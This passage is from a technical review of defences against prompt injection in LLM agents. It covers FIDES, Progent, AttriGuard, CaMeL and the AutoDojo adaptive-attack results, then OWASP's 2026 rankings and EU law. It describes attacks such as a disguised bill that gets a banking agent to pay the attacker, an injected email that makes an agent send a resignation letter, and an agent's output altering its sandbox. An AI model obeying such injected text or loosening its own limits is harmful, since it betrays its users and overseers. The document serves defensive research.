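FIDES avoids some of this loss by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a separate model answer a question about it. An answer limited to yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still be false. For example, a stranger's ticket could lead the separate model to answer that a healthy server has hung.

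With the rules on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. It averaged about 50% across all four groups of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent with the same rules and 84% for the basic agent without them. No injection succeeded against either agent with the rules on, while 152 succeeded against the basic agent without them. The rules therefore provide the security, and hiding the text lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the rules would otherwise prevent.

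The test made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, but an operator can't know in advance where attackers will put their text. The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so an attacker might still learn something from the order of the tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) adds that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

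### Permission policies in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. In the slow-connection example, the rules might let the agent search any log but restart only the name server. A call to restart the billing server would match no rule, so Progent would block it and tell the agent to continue with the user's task.

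A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, but by then it has read tool results, which may contain an injection. A solver, which is software that can prove whether any possible call meets a set of conditions, therefore compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

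A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, so an injection can't secretly give the agent new permissions. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the initial rules or misuse of the calls they allow. For example, a false report that the name server had hung could still lead the agent to restart it.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without substantially reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. But the software automatically approved every request for new permissions in this test, so the low rate reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, not how much the guarantee helped. The first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

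Attackers did slightly better on another benchmark, where Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues say that rules written by people who knew which tools to trust could stop all of these attacks.

### Checking what caused a tool call

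*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a legitimate tool call follows mainly from the user's request, while an injected call depends on the commanding tone of a stranger's text. The defence needs no labels or written permissions. Before each call, a language model rewrites what the agent has read so that it sounds less like an instruction. It turns structured data into plain sentences and replaces "you should restart the server" with "the text states that the server should be restarted". The agent then chooses its next step again using the rewritten text.

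If the agent makes the same call again, the software executes it. If the agent chooses the same tool but with different arguments, another model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. If the agent doesn't choose the tool again, the software blocks the call. The agent's previous actions stay the same in both runs so that small differences in planning don't add up and cause false alarms.

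None of the static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard. An agent using Llama 3.3 70B completed 54.4% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 59.8% without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed more tasks with the defence (67.4%) than without it (57.6%), which shows how much such results can vary for reasons other than the defence. Each task took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

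In an adaptive test with up to 200 attempts per scenario, attackers broke AttriGuard in 4 of 61 scenarios with Gemini (6.6%) and 6 of 61 with Llama (9.8%). They broke the detector PIGuard in more than half the scenarios with each model. Raising the limit to 500 attempts with Gemini didn't increase AttriGuard's failures.

He and colleagues don't claim a guarantee, because AttriGuard relies on language models to rewrite the text and judge the calls. They also excluded tasks in which the user lets an outside document fully determine an action. False reports might be another weak point, because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts. A ticket falsely claiming that the name server has hung could lead to the same restart in both runs.

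*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reruns steps to find out what caused an action. When outside text seems responsible, the software removes the instructions from it and the agent continues with the cleaned version. No attack succeeded in the main tests, and agents completed an average of 76.1% of tasks under attack. False alarms occurred in 2.1% to 5.2% of cases without an attack. A false alarm does less harm here than with a detector that discards the whole document, because the agent keeps most of the information it needs.

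### Ten defences against an adaptive attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a language model that revised each injection six times. The attacking model saw only how often its previous attempts had worked, and each injection had to work for several user requests. The table shows results for seven of the agents, all using GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Static attack success rate | Adaptive attack success rate | Tasks completed, adaptive attack |
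|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 41.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 45.8% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 42.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 45.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 49.6% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

PIGuard and DataFilter screen the text the agent reads, while the last four limit what the agent does. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a sensitive call if an important argument, such as the account to pay, comes from untrusted text instead of the user. ROPE shares several authors with AutoDojo.

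PIGuard failed because an injection does not have to look like an instruction. In one scenario, the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static attack adds a message addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. The adaptive attack turns the file into an ordinary-looking bill that names the attacker's account. PIGuard does not detect it, and the agent pays the attacker. CaMeL and ROPE can stop such a payment because their rules check where the account number came from.

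The adaptive rate is lower than the static rate in some rows because Ma and colleagues required the attacking model to produce new text, even when an existing injection worked better. A real attacker could use whichever was more effective, so 8.2% is the better estimate for Progent.

The attacker's budget was also small. Nasr and colleagues searched for much longer but didn't test any defence that limits an agent's actions, so the low rates for the last four defences don't show how well they would withstand a longer search. CaMeL seems most likely to hold up, because even a more persuasive injection can't add a line to the program.

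The protection was most useful for vague requests. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user let outside content determine the action, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, they succeeded at most 11% of the time for either kind of request. However, only four of the 57 user tasks left the action completely open.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent separately in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced the average attack success rate across three groups of tasks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The rate was 2.6% when the researchers tried to get Progent's rule-writing model to permit the harmful action by disguising it as a necessary, authorised step. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%,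 and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This was a small test with one hand-written adaptive attack, the weak model Qwen2.5-7B, and eight user tasks in each group. In one group, no attack worked even without Progent, so that group adds nothing to the comparison. The disguise may also have made the agent less likely to follow the injection. The result agrees with AutoDojo's, but it is weak evidence about attackers who search for the best wording.

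### How many tasks CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Independent tests found a much larger drop in task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, He and colleagues measured 38.0% with CaMeL and 57.6% without it. In AutoDojo, the drop ranged from about 25 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini to 51 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The developers' figure comes from o3, a strong reasoning model, and weaker models may write worse programs for CaMeL to run. But model weakness can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of the tasks without a defence.

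In the tests with Gemini, agents under attack completed about 42.5% of their tasks both with CaMeL and without any defence. The attacks had lowered the undefended agent's completion rate, while CaMeL's hardly changed. An operator whose agent is rarely attacked would still see fewer tasks completed with CaMeL most of the time.

CaMeL is also slow. With Gemini, a task took 165 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds without a defence and 32 seconds with AttriGuard. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to writing and running the program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the reading model. This delay may be acceptable for an overnight investigation of a fault, but not for a customer waiting in a chat.

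The benefit also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most of AutoDojo's attacks without a defence, and CaMeL reduced the adaptive attack success rate only from 1.8% to 0.5%, while task completion fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. On these figures alone, few operators would use CaMeL with this model. But Claude Opus 5 also looked resistant until it was tested against Gray Swan's stronger attacker, and an operator who might face such an attacker has more reason to accept lower task completion in exchange for a limit that doesn't depend on the model.

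### The Rule of Two and sandboxing

An operator can also limit the agent's abilities from the start. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an unsupervised agent should do no more than two of three things in any one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person should supervise the agent.

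The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because restarting a server counts as changing something. The telecom operator's agent does all three. The operator could split it into one agent that reads tickets and writes summaries, and another that restarts services using only the operator's own measurements. If the second agent also read the summaries, a stranger's text could still reach it.

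An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm. Willison has pointed out that untrusted input and the power to change things are dangerous together even without private data. The rule is therefore useful for finding risky designs quickly, but following it doesn't guarantee safety.

Sandboxing means running an agent, or the code it writes, in an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials. The telecom operator could let the agent run diagnostic scripts on a read-only copy of the logs, without giving it a password for the billing server. An injected script could not then alter the original logs.

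A sandbox can catch actions that a policy on tool calls misses. When Progent runs as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, for example, it can't check the agent's built-in tools. A sandbox around the whole agent restricts both kinds of tool. This works only if the isolation software has no flaw the agent can exploit and the administrator has put nothing valuable inside. The sandbox also can't prevent misuse of access the agent needs. If the job includes restarting the billing server, the sandbox has to allow that command.

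### Human approval

Many of these designs leave difficult cases to a person. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action that depends on untrusted data, and Progent can ask for approval before expanding the agent's permissions. In Progent's tests, only 6% of the proposed policy changes needed approval.

Progent's attack success rate on AgentDojo was 1.0% in the main test, which approved every request automatically, and fell to zero with human review. For the human review, Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow transfers to arbitrary recipients and would always reject an attacker's address. Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. The small difference between the two rates suggests that the rules themselves stopped most of these static attacks. A careless reviewer would do more damage in a design that relied more heavily on approval.

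People who see too many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. If an engineer is asked to approve 40 actions a day and one in 2,000 is malicious, a malicious request will appear about once every ten working weeks. Costa et al. and Narisetty et al. both warn about approval fatigue, but neither group measured how much it weakens a defence.

An attacker can also try to persuade the reviewer. An engineer who sees only the agent's explanation may believe a false diagnosis, especially if the agent has added true details to it, as in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. A better approval request would show the exact command and which parts of it came from a stranger's text. CaMeL and FIDES already record this information.

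### Who writes the policies

Software can enforce limits on an agent only after someone has set them, and CaMeL needs policies written for each application. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because it would have required extensive new policies. In an earlier test on that benchmark, CaMeL let no attacks through but also completed no tasks.

Progent leaves most of this work to a language model, which doesn't always produce usable rules. On AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 46.7% without it, while the adaptive attack success rate with Progent was still 12.7%. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks and the attack success rate was 2.9%. An organisation can also give Progent fixed rules that override the model's, such as a ban on restarting the billing server. Writing these rules is probably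 the best use of an administrator's time, because a few bans on the most harmful actions apply to every task.

Labels need the same care. CaMeL and FIDES normally treat the user's request as trusted, so they also trust any text from a stranger that the user pastes into it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so one missing label can let an injection through. The telecom operator could easily make a similar mistake by trusting its logs because its own servers write them, even though they can contain user names chosen by strangers.

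## What practitioners and official bodies conclude

Security practitioners still rank prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. It came first for the third edition running in the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which the software security foundation OWASP (2026) updated in August. However, prompt injection accounts for few recorded incidents, and Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it would have dropped off the list if OWASP had ranked risks by incident counts alone.

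### How OWASP compiled the list

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project this time also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The practitioners' vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and the records one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the vote.

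| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intentions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Flawed or hostile models, data and software from outside suppliers |
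| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or with the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of computing time or money |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong output that people or software act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of developers' instructions, tool descriptions and similar text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how a system stores and retrieves documents for the model |
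| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

Input perturbation has no entry of its own, so the list offers little help with the telecom operator's traffic classifier.

The rise of excessive agency has the best support, because it appears in both the practitioners' vote and the incident record. The two differ most on misinformation, which ranks near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. The security company Mend.io concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures have no attacker, but a count of incidents doesn't show what each one cost.

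According to Mend.io, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth because of the vote, when companies were starting to see the cost on their invoices. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into hundreds of operations, and that an agent stuck in a loop can use up a budget without any attacker. This rise is therefore weak evidence that denial-of-service attacks have become more common. The laboratory results are a better reason to take the risk seriously, and they support the new edition's advice, described in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), to limit tokens and spending as well as the number of requests.

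The weighting alone doesn't obviously explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so its average would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure ranked near second in both the vote and the incident data, so its average rank of about 2 would have beaten prompt injection's. OWASP must therefore have given prompt injection credit for a large lead in the vote or made an allowance for its low incident count. Invicti describes OWASP's explanation of the low count as the main reason prompt injection kept its position, so the case for that position depends heavily on whether the explanation is right.

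### Why the incident count is low

OWASP's explanation is that teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. The count would then reflect the money companies spend on defence and understate the danger. This is possible, but the same count could arise in other ways, because

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share of successes recorded

The invented figures below all produce 100 recorded incidents.

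| Explanation | Attempts | Success rate | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Few attempts | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |
| Poor records | 100,000 | 10% | 1% |

Defence probably helps keep the count low, since models ignored nearly all the injected text that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web. But OWASP's explanation is hard to reconcile with what some of its own people say. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. In Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel says that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Mature security teams may well stop most attacks on their own organisations, but they can't keep the count low at the others.

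The web surveys suggest that serious attempts are rare. Criminals may have easier ways to make money, in which case practitioners overrate the present danger. Advait Patel, who works on another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has caused harm. Prompt injection is also the oldest and best-known attack specific to language models, so it comes to mind easily.

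Some of the people behind the list have a commercial interest in alarming readers. Constantin (2026) points out in The Next Web that Wilson works for the security company Exabeam, and OWASP announced several new sponsors from the security industry in September. This interest could lead them to overstate every risk on the list, but it doesn't explain why injection comes first, because security companies can sell protection against most of the other risks too.

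Records are also especially likely to miss injections, because victims often don't notice them. Some cases also fit more than one category. If an email makes an assistant leak a file, the case could reasonably count as injection or disclosure.

The low count is probably due more to few serious attempts and poor records than to strong defence. A good test would compare incidents per agent at organisations with strong and weak defences, but vulnerability databases don't contain that information. Without it, OWASP's explanation is hard to refute, because its supporters can read a low count as successful defence and a high one as proof of danger.

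First place may still be right despite today's low count, because a ranking of risks should also reflect what could happen next. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

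### Whether anyone can solve it

David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection, because models don't inherently separate instructions from data. His strongest point is that a company will plan for the damage if it expects the flaw to remain, but may give an agent powers it shouldn't have if it expects a product to fix the flaw. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

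OpenAI came to a similar view in December 2025. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission carries some weight because it was against OpenAI's commercial interest, as the company was selling an agent that reads web pages and clicks on things in the user's browser.

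OpenAI is more hopeful about reducing the risk. It built an automated attacker that tests an injection on a simulated agent, reads the agent's complete reasoning and actions, and revises the text before choosing a final version. In one case, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks. Outsiders can't read this reasoning and usually have less computing power, so the company hopes to find new attacks before they do and keep making them harder to carry out.

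This is a reasonable aim, since companies employ people even though people fall for scams. But the scale is different with AI agents, because one trick may work on many copies of the same agent on the same day.

Those who consider the problem nearly solved in some products rely on measured results. The Decoder bases its suggestion on the browser test in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on. Without the safeguards, 3.7% succeeded. Auto mode scans incoming text for injections and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both layers as well as the model. If each layer stopped 90% of the attacks that reached it, the rate would fall to

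3.7% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.037%

or about one attack in 2,700. A vendor that controls the whole product can also update any of these parts when someone finds a new attack. For a user who wants help with ordinary web pages, that may be all that "solved" needs to mean.

The calculation assumes that the second layer works equally well against attacks that fooled the first, but a skilled attacker would look for text that gets past both. In coding tests without safeguards, a stronger attacker succeeded about 91% of the time against the same model, which shows how much practice can help. David C and OpenAI are talking about a guarantee, while The Decoder is talking about a rate in one product, so all of them could be right. The low rate is a good reason to let such an agent read the web, but not to let it make large payments without further checks, because a determined attacker needs only one success.

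### Agreement on limiting the damage

Practitioners agree more about what to do than about how bad the problem is. OWASP's main advice is to build the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Wilson's version, as summarised by Constantin, includes read-only tools, requests made with the user's own limited permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Tests of CaMeL and similar designs support this advice, but they also showed that such limits can stop an agent from completing many of its tasks.

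David C relays a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a customer's ticket, the telecom operator's agent could not restart the billing server or search the logs, because the customer has no right to do either. The operator would have to split the work between agents or accept some risk.

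He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it. Logging helps less against an attacker who has already practised on a private copy.

Limits on what an agent can do may also fail. Poireault reports Fogel's warning that lists of permitted commands have made some attacks easier because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Operators therefore have to consider what an attacker could do with the permitted commands, and keep the sandbox's settings where the agent can't change them.

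Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, rejects part of the consensus. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh each time, and that agents need enough freedom to find and repair their own security gaps. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and learning from them. That could work well for a mistaken restart, but feedback comes too late for a leaked customer database. A fixed rule can also block the few actions an operator never wants without having to predict everything an agent might do.

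### Guidance from governments and standards bodies

Most official advice is voluntary. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to decide whether they need AI in these systems, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and have a way to run the equipment safely when the AI fails. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. For a power company, following this advice matters more than having a somewhat better attack detector, because it limits the harm a misled model can do to the grid.

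NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary as well. It gives engineers common names for attacks and describes the limits of known defences, but sets no required level of robustness. Unlike OWASP's list, it covers input perturbation in detail. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, including against indirect injection, and the following month it announced an initiative on agent standards.

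Technical standards are more specific about what companies should do. David C links his advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a European specification of baseline security for AI systems. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free security guide, describes the security standard for the EU AI Act as a draft. OWASP says its guide shaped both this draft and the international standard ISO/IEC 27090, so their agreement with OWASP shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

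### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes some of this advice a legal duty, but only for high-risk systems. Providers must make these systems appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs include input perturbation and probably prompt injection, which the Act doesn't name. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's performance, which could cover some denial-of-service attacks. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

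The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Under the postponement the EU's Parliament and Council agreed in 2026, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or critical infrastructure. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

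Even then, Article 15 would probably not apply to any of the telecom operator's three systems. AI in critical digital infrastructure counts as high-risk if it is a safety component. The traffic classifier is used only for cybersecurity, and the Act's introductory text excludes such components. The public chat answers questions about tariffs, which is not a safety function. The operations agent can cause an outage, but its job is to find and repair faults, not to protect people or equipment from physical harm.

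Part of another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is already in force. Constantin explains that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Most of the other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The reports should give authorities a better record of real attacks, but the public may not see all of it.

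This law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A vendor whose software lets an injected email run commands on users' computers may have to report the flaw. But if the telecom operator allows its own agent to restart the billing server and a stranger's ticket triggers a restart, there may be no product flaw for a manufacturer to report.
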